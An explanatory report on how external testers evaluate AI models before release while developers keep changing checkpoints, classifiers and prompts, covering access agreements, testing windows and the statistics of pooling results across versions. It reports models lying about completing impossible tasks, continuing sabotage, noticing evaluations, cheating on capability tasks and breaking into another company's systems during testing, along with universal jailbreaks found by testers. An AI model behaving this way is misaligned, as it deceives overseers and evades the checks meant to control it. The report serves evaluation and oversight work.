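# Testing AI models while developers are still changing them

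## What external testers measure and what developers change

Pre-deployment testing takes place before an AI model's public release. Outside organizations do some of it, usually while the developer is still changing the model. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, took six hours to find a method that bypassed the protections of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the protections, but the institute could not verify the final ones because the version it received had a configuration fault, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model.

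### The parts of a deployed system

The "model" that a user interacts with is a stack of parts, most of which the developer can change separately. The base is a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at one moment in training. The weights hold both the model's abilities and its trained tendency to refuse certain requests. The developer adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. The developer also provides tools, such as web search or control of a computer, and chooses settings, such as how much computation the model may spend on an answer.

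Other programs check both users' messages and the model's answers. For GPT-5.6, a family of three models from summer 2026, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to decide whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reasons about the content, sorts it into a threat category and blocks it if the risk is high. On two of the three models, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes, and can pause an answer midway while a separate check decides whether it is harmful. OpenAI can also suspend or ban an account that keeps probing, and it gives vetted security researchers and biologists "trusted access", which lets the same model help them with more.

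In this report, "safeguards" means everything meant to stop misuse: trained refusals, classifiers, monitors and account bans. A configuration is the exact combination of checkpoint, safeguards, system prompt, tools and settings that a given request reaches, and two customers can reach different configurations on the same day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the agent if it seems to be exceeding its instructions. The monitor covers most ways of using the model with tools, but OpenAI leaves it off in one of its programming interfaces. In another, it can raise an alert on some requests but cannot pause the conversation.

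Developers can change some parts of an AI system much faster than others. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that led the model to flatter users, and on 28 April it began to roll the update back, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its first remedy, a new system prompt, went out overnight, according to an OpenAI employee quoted in Willison (2025). Within about a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the update, the update with a new system prompt, and the earlier version again.

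| Part | Possible within hours | Slower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint | Switch to another saved checkpoint | Train new behaviour into the weights (days or more) |
| System prompt | Rewrite it | |
| Classifiers and monitors | Move a threshold, reword the policy a monitor applies | Retrain a classifier on new attacks (days) |
| Account rules | Ban an account, widen or narrow trusted access | Vet new users |
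| Tools and settings | Add a tool, raise a limit | Train the model to use a new tool well |

The times are approximate and depend on how a developer organises its releases. The parts also depend on one another. For example, OpenAI trains separate classifiers to monitor each model's internal activity, because the patterns differ between models. Retraining the same model heavily enough would presumably require new classifiers too.

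Settings can change a test result, even though they seem the least important of these parts. GPT-5.5 Pro has the same weights as GPT-5.5 and differs only in running more computation in parallel, but OpenAI tests it separately where it thinks the difference could affect the risk. In September 2026, OpenAI had to correct the published scores of its own model Astra on a set of medical questions, nineteen days after release. It had run the test with a wrong configuration, even though it could see every setting.

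### Who tests, and for what

A handful of external testers recur in developers' safety reports:

- UK AISI has tested leading AI systems since November 2023. Until February 2025 its name was the AI Safety Institute.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its American counterpart, tests for cyber, biological and other national-security risks.
- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) estimates how long a software task a model can complete on its own.
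- Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning deception or sabotage by the model itself.
- SecureBio tests biological knowledge and the safeguards around it.
- Irregular, a security company, tests skill at cyberattack.

Developers also hire private firms for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI used four such firms for GPT-5.6 and four for Astra.

External testers run three kinds of tests. A capability test measures what a model can do. UK AISI had GPT-5.5 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed it in one of ten attempts. Refusals interfere with capability tests because they don't show whether the model could have done the task. Developers therefore often give testers a reduced-refusal version, a copy of the model with refusals or filters removed. This is also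 called a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines as one that answers any request, even a harmful one. CAISI's experts tested the launch version of GPT-5.5 and switched to the reduced-refusal version when they hit a refusal. So a capability result doesn't show what the public can get out of a model, a caveat that UK AISI attached to its own GPT-5.5 results, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

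Safeguard tests measure how hard misuse is, often as the time that skilled attackers need. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, gives about five hours for biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests to the same model, and attributes the gap to where companies have invested. The most important finding is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for many different prohibited requests. OpenAI reasons that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker without a universal jailbreak would need a new trick for each exchange, and the effort would soon become prohibitive. Good safeguard tests also count the harmless requests that a system refuses. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguarded configuration refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from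 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, but it allowed only 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99% for Sol.

An alignment test measures how a model tends to behave, including when no user wants any harm. When Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. A weakness of these tests is that models sometimes notice them. When UK AISI placed GPT-5.6 Sol partway through an act of sabotage, the model continued it in about 1% of cases, but in 9% it showed some awareness that it was being evaluated, so the 1% rate may not hold in ordinary use.

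Different kinds of test can interfere with each other. When METR measured the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected so much cheating that it did not consider the result robust. The model had exploited bugs in the tasks or used forbidden strategies.

### Finding faults and measuring a system

External testers do two jobs that require opposite things of the developer. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists both among an outside evaluator's roles: independently checking companies' claims about their models, and being a "constructive partner" that helps companies make them safer.

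When external testing aims to find and fix faults, developers should change the system as faults are found, even if that makes measurement less clean. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August, UK AISI tested prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tested them again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) records more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from those months. Some led to product fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of its classifiers. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product in which the model operates a computer. By combining two security flaws with an attack on the model itself, CAISI could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

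Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI a series of versions of the classifiers that guard its Claude models. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured the whole safeguard architecture instead of patching the specific weakness, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). This was about as good an outcome as testers looking for flaws can hope for, but it also meant that any earlier measurement of the classifiers' strength applied to a design Anthropic had since changed.

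A success rate, or the number of hours to a jailbreak, applies only to the configuration that was tested. If the developer patches the system partway through testing, a figure pooled across both versions doesn't accurately describe either one. OpenAI's internal attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a success rate can change between configurations. With all blocking switched off, the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search let the model solve 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. With the same jailbreak, the model solved 10.0% under the safeguards in place during the first round of testing, and 0% after further mitigations.

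This is why UK AISI calls an evaluation a "snapshot" and considers the science too young to certify that a system is safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also describes outside reviews of a company's safety reasoning as point-in-time assessments that may miss how a system evolves.

The two jobs also call for different access. A tester looking for faults works fastest when they can see how the safeguards work internally, so OpenAI showed UK AISI the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off account bans during the tests. Outside attackers have neither advantage, and OpenAI notes that UK AISI could therefore find failures that malicious users would find much harder to reach. The time it takes to jailbreak a model under these conditions probably understates the effort an outsider would need, even if nobody changed anything during the test.

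One engagement often has to serve both to measure a model and to find faults for its developer to fix, although separate engagements would be tidier. This is partly because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, few outside organisations can assess these models rigorously and securely. Time before a launch is also short. The government institutes' agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are voluntary, and early warning of faults is a large part of what a company gets in return for giving testers access to its safeguards. Testers who find a serious fault during a measurement would also struggle to justify withholding it until the measurement is done.

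### Why the changes continue up to launch

Developers would keep changing their models even if testers reported nothing, because they usually add safeguards late in the process. In the two-stage process that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a company first assesses what a model can do, then applies and assesses the corresponding safeguards only if the model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI followed this order with Astra. When it judged that the model might reach "Critical", the level of cyber capability that requires its strictest safeguards, it delayed parts of the development and release for several weeks while it strengthened them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, mentions a new wave of red teaming still in progress. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

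Developers also have a reason to loosen safeguards, because refusing too much drives away legitimate users. Advisers to OpenAI identified kinds of defensive security work that GPT-5.5 should allow. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI cut needless refusals in biology, and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. Its safety score on the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. A tester who had measured only GPT-5.5 would have missed this small drop.

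Developers also keep changing models after release. OpenAI issued a separate safety document for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, with new results on prohibited content and jailbreaks, though the model kept the same name.

Readers of a pre-deployment result mainly need to know whether it still holds for the system people will use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) said of GPT-5.5's final safeguards, "All we have to rely on is OpenAI's word." The article acknowledged that the updated safeguards might be robust, but objected that no independent body had been able to find out.

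"The system people will use" can also mean more than one system, and a test result for one can be badly wrong for another. Under the default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that an attacker could use a given software flaw. For defenders with OpenAI's Daybreak Blue level of trusted access, it completed 92%.

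## Agreeing on access and time

The developer has to agree to which of these systems an external tester sees, and for how long. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on companies' goodwill. CAISI and the private testers also need the developer's consent.

### What the agreements provide

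On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by NIST, the institute's parent agency. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

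In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its older agreements to match the Trump administration's AI policy. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

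Neither announcement mentions a minimum number of days, a right to the final checkpoint, or a duty to tell the tester when the model changes. The 2026 agreements are deliberately loose, and NIST described them as drafted with the flexibility to respond quickly to advances in AI. That is reasonable when developers release models every few weeks, but someone has to settle the details again for each model.

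Evaluators' access varies between models. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a set-up guide, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and a version without guardrails. For GPT-4.5, METR had only an earlier checkpoint.

Testers also depend on what the developer tells them. METR's conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, relied partly on OpenAI's assurances that the company had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true for its assessment and did not verify them independently.

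### Who approves the text

OpenAI's private testers sign non-disclosure agreements. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require testers to submit any publication for written approval. The confidential material includes OpenAI's non-public models and all their outputs. A version or snapshot is "non-public" if the public cannot use it on the day the tester wants to publish. Another excerpt exempts results obtained with the version that OpenAI has made generally available.

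When a model changes before release, the exemption lets a tester publish results for the released version without OpenAI's approval, but not results for the checkpoint it replaced. A tester who wants to show that the two versions behave differently therefore still needs approval. The duty of confidentiality in that excerpt lapses after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people will be using either version.

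OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. It describes its review of their reports as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol fits that description. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report, on the informal understanding that they were looking only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

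METR works with Anthropic under an unpaid agreement. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, according to METR (2026).

Anthropic and METR agreed on more explicit terms for METR's deeper review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR still published its main conclusions about risk, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

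This is better for readers than silent editing because they can see the gaps. A similar right would be useful when models change during testing. A tester could state that the developer had replaced the checkpoint on a certain date, even if the reason stayed secret. A competitor would probably learn little from that.

### How long testers have had

Developers don't report access windows consistently. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, has the fullest list, with quotes from the developers' system cards and the testers' reports. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 researched the list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so a few details could be wrong. The table below uses this list for every model up to GPT-5.5. The window for Claude Mythos 5.1 comes from METR (2026), and METR reported a window of the same length for Opus 5.5. The last column converts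 each window into working days.

| Model and release | Tester | Access or testing time | Working days (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before launch | 5 |
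| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April, two checkpoints | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |
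| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some give the time a tester had access and others the time it spent working. Access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Sonnet 4.5. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since for many models nobody has disclosed how long testers had.

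In July 2026, some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The table supports this only in part. UK AISI's time fell by half between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but METR had twice as long with Anthropic's models in September 2026 as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Besides having limited time, testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how many requests it accepts, so they can't make up for a lost day by running twice as many tests the next.

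When testers have little time, they do less of their own testing. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on a minimal set of 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's abilities. The tasks were not hard enough to provide one. METR (2026) concluded that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

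For Mythos 5.1, three months later, METR relied mainly on information from the developer, Anthropic, and supplemented it with its own tests. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. This was probably a sensible use of ten days, because no outside group could run 212 benchmarks in that time. But it makes the assessment less independent, and the tester needs to know which checkpoint produced each of the developer's scores as well as its own.

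### What a mid-test change costs

Suppose a tester has ten working days and needs two to set up. Setting up means connecting the tester's own software to the model, checking that answers arrive intact, and running some familiar tasks to see whether the scores look plausible. On the morning of day six, the developer supplies a new checkpoint, and the tester has to repeat the set-up.

| Working days | No change | New checkpoint on day six |
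| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Set up | Set up |
| 3–5 | Test checkpoint A | Test checkpoint A |
| 6–7 | Test checkpoint A | Set up again |
| 8–10 | Test checkpoint A | Test checkpoint B |

The change takes up two of the eight days of testing and leaves only three for checkpoint B, the one closer to release. If the tester can run 50 attempts a day, that allows 150 attempts on checkpoint B, instead of the 400 they could have run on a single model over all eight days.

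This matters most for rare behaviour. If the tester looks for sabotage and never sees any, a common rule of thumb is that the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of attempts, with 95% confidence. That limit is 0.75% after 400 attempts and 2% after 150. The tester could ignore the new checkpoint and finish the original plan, but would have a precise result for a model that the developer has already replaced.

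If the window is *N* days, the new checkpoint arrives at the start of day *c* and set-up takes *s* days, then *N* − (*c* − 1) − *s* days are left to test it. In the ten-day example, this gives 10 − 5 − 2 = 3 days. A change on day nine or later leaves no time for testing. Doubling the window to twenty days leaves 13 days after the same change on day six, more than four times as many. With three working days, as UK AISI had for Opus 4.6, a two-day set-up leaves one day of testing if nothing changes, and none if a new checkpoint arrives on day two.

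Two days is an assumption. A tester with well-automated tests might need only a few hours for a new checkpoint that uses the same interface. But even small technical differences can cause trouble. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the interface had no option to request several answers at once, so METR's agent software used more tokens (word fragments) per action. METR raised the token limit to 32 million per attempt, the highest it had ever used.

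Developers sometimes change models even during short testing windows. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before launch, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

### The norm of twenty business days

Two documents from 2025, both quoted by miclchen, propose a much longer period. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to certain safety measures, treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most of the risks it covers and most ways of testing for them (Appendix 3.4). AEF-1, a standard for the conditions of external evaluations, is narrower. It calls at least 20 business days "often necessary" when the system is "substantially novel". A developer could argue that a model like Opus 4.6, which came ten weeks after Opus 4.5,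 is not substantially novel, but that argument has less force under the Code.

None of the testing periods in the table reaches the norm of 20 working days, though GPT-5's came closest. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before OpenAI released the model on 7 August, but METR's evaluation took only three weeks of that time. In September 2026, METR had ten days with Anthropic's models, half the norm.

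The Code also requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose giving testers more access when the change between models is larger. For a minor update, testers might only send requests and read the answers. For a large jump in capability, they would also see some of the model's internal workings, and for a step change they would have full access, including the ability to retrain the model.

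Longer windows let testers design tests for the particular model, debug them and run them again. But the developer's staff have to supervise the evaluation, the release may slip, and giving outsiders more access creates more chances for leaks. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as a dedicated liaison for the testers and accounts that expire automatically.

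They also recommend stable access, meaning that a tester can keep using the same model after the developer has updated it. The tester in the ten-day example could then return to checkpoint A to check whether a surprising result on B was new. Twenty days of access to a model that changes every few days might be less useful than ten days with one that stays available. Neither of the two sentences on 20 business days requires the model to stay the same.

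### The dispute of September and October 2026

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI. The model is for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and only vetted users can get it. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The company explained that only a set of US organisations had access so far, and that it was working with the US government to include others in the US and abroad. UK AISI did test OpenAI's Astra, which came out the same week.

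The US government had already banned exports of Anthropic's previous generation of models that summer, after the Department of Commerce raised concerns that users could bypass the guardrails. It later restored access.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior US official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said this was already the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

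*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request affected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had launched on 22 September. It was the second time in a month that UK AISI had missed an Anthropic model.

The US government then reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic's models had bypassed the institute for almost six weeks, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1.

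Even without a ban, if UK AISI went second and the launch date were fixed, it would lose a day for every day US agencies spent on their review. Suppose ten working days remain before launch and the US review takes five. UK AISI then has five days, and if set-up takes two, it has three for testing.

It would probably also receive a later checkpoint than the Americans did. That checkpoint might be closer to the released model, but the two governments could no longer easily compare their results. The 2024 plan for close collaboration between the institutes would work better if both tested the same checkpoint at the same time.

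### Whether any law requires access

The reversal gave UK AISI no right of access to the next model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could do that, and they advise the institute to build up other kinds of work in case access fails again.

American testers are in a similar position. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes short windows and limited connections to that. On 9 October 2026 President Trump's AI task force said that developers must tell the government about security incidents involving their models. This requirement does not give testers access before release.

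The EU comes closest to requiring developers to give external evaluators access. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and lets the European Commission run its own evaluations. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to giving external evaluators adequate access and time. But this does not entitle UK AISI, CAISI or METR to see a particular checkpoint by a particular date.

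### Testing earlier than launch

Some testers think launch is the wrong deadline for testing. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, contrasts AI with consumer products such as cars, for which crash tests before sale make sense because the main danger is to the people who will use them. A powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal its weights, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals while the developer is using it for research. A test in the last week before launch comes too late to prevent these harms. METR therefore recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and try to forecast a model's capabilities before training it.

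This case grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's models autonomously broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a smart misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests.

The incident shows that a model can cause harm before release. But it happened during a test, so earlier testing could make such accidents happen sooner unless developers contain their models better. Chan replied that earlier testing, tighter containment and monitoring all help, but that it remains hard to securely contain something much smarter than its builders.

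METR called testing before launch likely necessary, though insufficient. Misuse by the public mostly begins at release. Developers usually add safeguards late, so no one can measure them months ahead. It therefore makes sense to move many capability and alignment tests earlier, while most safeguard tests have to stay close to launch.

Results from earlier testing also have more time to go out of date. METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026 and concern an early snapshot of the model. METR (2026) published them on 9 November, almost seven weeks later. In an interval that long, a developer can act on the findings but can also change the model further.

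METR tried a way around this problem with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by assessing the next six months of OpenAI's development as well as the model itself. It first measured the model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time, at 2 hours 42 minutes. METR then estimated how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing and projected that growth forward. As a precaution, it assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in-house 60 days earlier, and so be further ahead than the public could see. The high end of the projection was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose the catastrophic risks it was considering.

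This kind of conclusion covers checkpoints that nobody has trained yet, so it mostly still holds if the developer replaces a checkpoint during the test. It fails if progress suddenly speeds up, as METR acknowledged. It also needs a measure that keeps working as models improve. By June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if it counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. That range is too wide for METR to have used the result to check its earlier projection.

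Evaluators can answer some questions only if they start early and have access to the developer's internal systems. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could never establish whether further training was merely teaching OpenAI's models to evade monitoring. Its October 2026 review of Anthropic drew on much more internal information than its tests of individual models had, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from that review.

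## Defining the system under test and what a change does to the result

Once testers have access, they have to establish exactly what their scores will describe. The model's name is not precise enough. In April 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the model completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. No model had yet completed "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system. UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

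Two checkpoints were both called Mythos Preview, which confused people. Some commentators argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5 at cyberattack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that they were right about the early checkpoint, which some testers had benchmarked. The checkpoint Anthropic gave to participants in Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme, was much stronger.

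In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) traces such mistakes to broad nouns. A developer tests "the model", a customer uses "the model", and people assume the two are the same. Reynolds argues that one result supports another only if the two match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if separate evidence bridges the gap. In pre-deployment testing, the object is the configuration and the population is the set of tasks or attacks. The conditions include the tester's tools and limits, and the outcome depends on how the tester scores an attempt.

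UK AISI states some of its results in roughly this form. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in its suite. This much detail is probably enough for a released model that rarely changes. For an unreleased one, readers also need to know the checkpoint, safeguards, system prompt and dates.

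### What each change voids

The table gives rules of thumb for whether a result still applies after the developer changes the configuration.

| Change | Capability test | Safeguard test | Alignment test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New checkpoint | Retest. Earlier successes probably carry over, earlier failures don't | Retest. Refusals may differ, and classifiers that monitor internal activity may no longer fit | Retest |
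| Classifier update | Stands if the classifiers were off during the test | Success rates and hours to a jailbreak no longer apply. Rerun the known attacks | Mostly stands, unless the classifier can interrupt the model mid-task |
| System prompt edit | Mostly stands, especially if the tester used its own prompt | Rerun a sample, or everything if the edit concerns refusals | Retest the behaviour that the edit concerns and sample the rest |
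| Tool added | Old score becomes a minimum | Stands for plain questions and answers. Test attacks that use the tool | Retest, because the model can now do more |
| Token limit raised | Old score becomes a minimum | Short attacks stand. Rerun long ones | Short tasks stand. Rerun long ones |

A new checkpoint undermines earlier results more than any other change, but it doesn't affect all capability results equally. More training usually adds abilities, so a finding that a model can do a task tends to last longer than a finding that it can't. For example, the finding that no model could complete Cooling Tower no longer held after the next checkpoint of Mythos Preview, but the finding that Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones did.

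However, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, according to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*. In one of OpenAI's own tests, a model passed if it evaded a firewall at least once in 16 trials. OpenAI reported at the launch of GPT-5.5 that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed, GPT-5.4 had failed and GPT-5.5 had passed.

Classifier updates are the most common change in the last days before a launch, and they have little effect on capability testing. UK AISI normally has the developer's cyber classifiers switched off when it measures capability, so a stricter classifier doesn't change its scores. But the same update can make a week of safeguard testing obsolete.

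Changes to a system prompt are easy to overlook because the weights stay the same. OpenAI tested and released several models with extra instructions in the system prompt to stop them overwriting users' data. For GPT-5.6, it trained this behavior into the weights instead, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Deleting a few lines from the earlier models' system prompts could have changed their results on the overwriting test.

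Changing the token limit can affect a capability score as much as changing the model. When UK AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, one recent model's 80% time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so testers can't use a fixed correction to convert scores from one limit to another.

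### Pooling results from different versions

Suppose an attack succeeds in 30% of attempts before a patch and 10% after it. A tester who makes 100 attempts on each version gets 30 successes and then 10, for a pooled rate of 40 out of 200, or 20%. If the patch arrives later, so that the tester makes 150 attempts before it and 50 after, there are 45 + 5 = 50 successes, and the pooled rate is 25%. Neither pooled rate is the attack's success rate against either version, and the rate rose only because more of the attempts came before the patch.

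In general, if a tester makes *n*₁ attempts on a version with success rate *p*₁, *n*₂ attempts on a version with rate *p*₂, and so on up to version *k*, the expected pooled rate is a weighted average:

*P* = (*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*p*ₖ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ)

The weights are each version's share of the attempts, so they depend on the tester's schedule, not on how safe the system is.

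Pooling also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. With 200 attempts, the usual 95% margin of error around 20% is about 5.5 percentage points, giving a range of 14.5% to 25.5%, which excludes both versions' true rates. More attempts would narrow the range without bringing it closer to either true rate.

Pooling results from before and after a patch can even rank two systems in the wrong order, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose attacks on system X succeed at the rates above, 30% before its patch and 10% after, while attacks on system Y succeed 32% of the time before its patch and 12% after. The tester makes 150 attempts on X before its patch and 50 after, but 50 on Y before its patch and 150 after. The pooled success rate is 25% for X and (16 + 18) / 200 = 17% for Y, so Y looks safer even though attacks on it succeed more often at both stages.

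The remedy is to report each version separately, which requires knowing when the change happened. A pooled rate of 20% could come from rates of 30% and 10%, 40% and 0%, or no change at all. Splitting the data also makes each estimate less precise. In the example with 150 and 50 attempts, the patched version is closer to release but has the less precise estimate. Its 10% rate has a margin of error of about 8 points because it is based on only 50 attempts.

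Testers can make the same mistake with time. They might attack one version for four hours without success, then break a new version after six more hours of testing because the developer changed the classifiers in between. Reporting "ten hours to a jailbreak" would be wrong for both versions. Testers failed to break the old version in four hours, and they broke the new one in six after already spending four hours learning how the old one worked.

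Pooling results from before and after a change is harmless when the change could not have affected them, for example when the developer updates a biology classifier during a cyber capability test with all classifiers off. Pooling can also be right when users receive a mix of versions, as they do during a gradual rollout. But the tester should then weight each version's results by its share of users, which will rarely match its share of the test attempts.

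Testers sometimes mix versions deliberately. CAISI's experts switched between two versions of GPT-5.5 to get past refusals, and judged the model marginally more capable at cyber tasks than GPT-5.3-Codex. Switching is a sensible way to explore what a model can do, but it would be a poor way to calculate a success rate because the share of work done on each version depended on how often the launch version refused.

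### When the tester improves as well

Reporting results separately for each version doesn't show whether a patch worked, because by the second round testers know which requests trigger the classifiers and have better attacks. The difference in success rate between the first and second rounds therefore reflects both the changes to the system and the testers' experience.

To separate the two, testers can run both sets of attacks on both versions. The figures here are invented:

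| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old attacks | 30% | 10% |
| New attacks | 50% | 25% |

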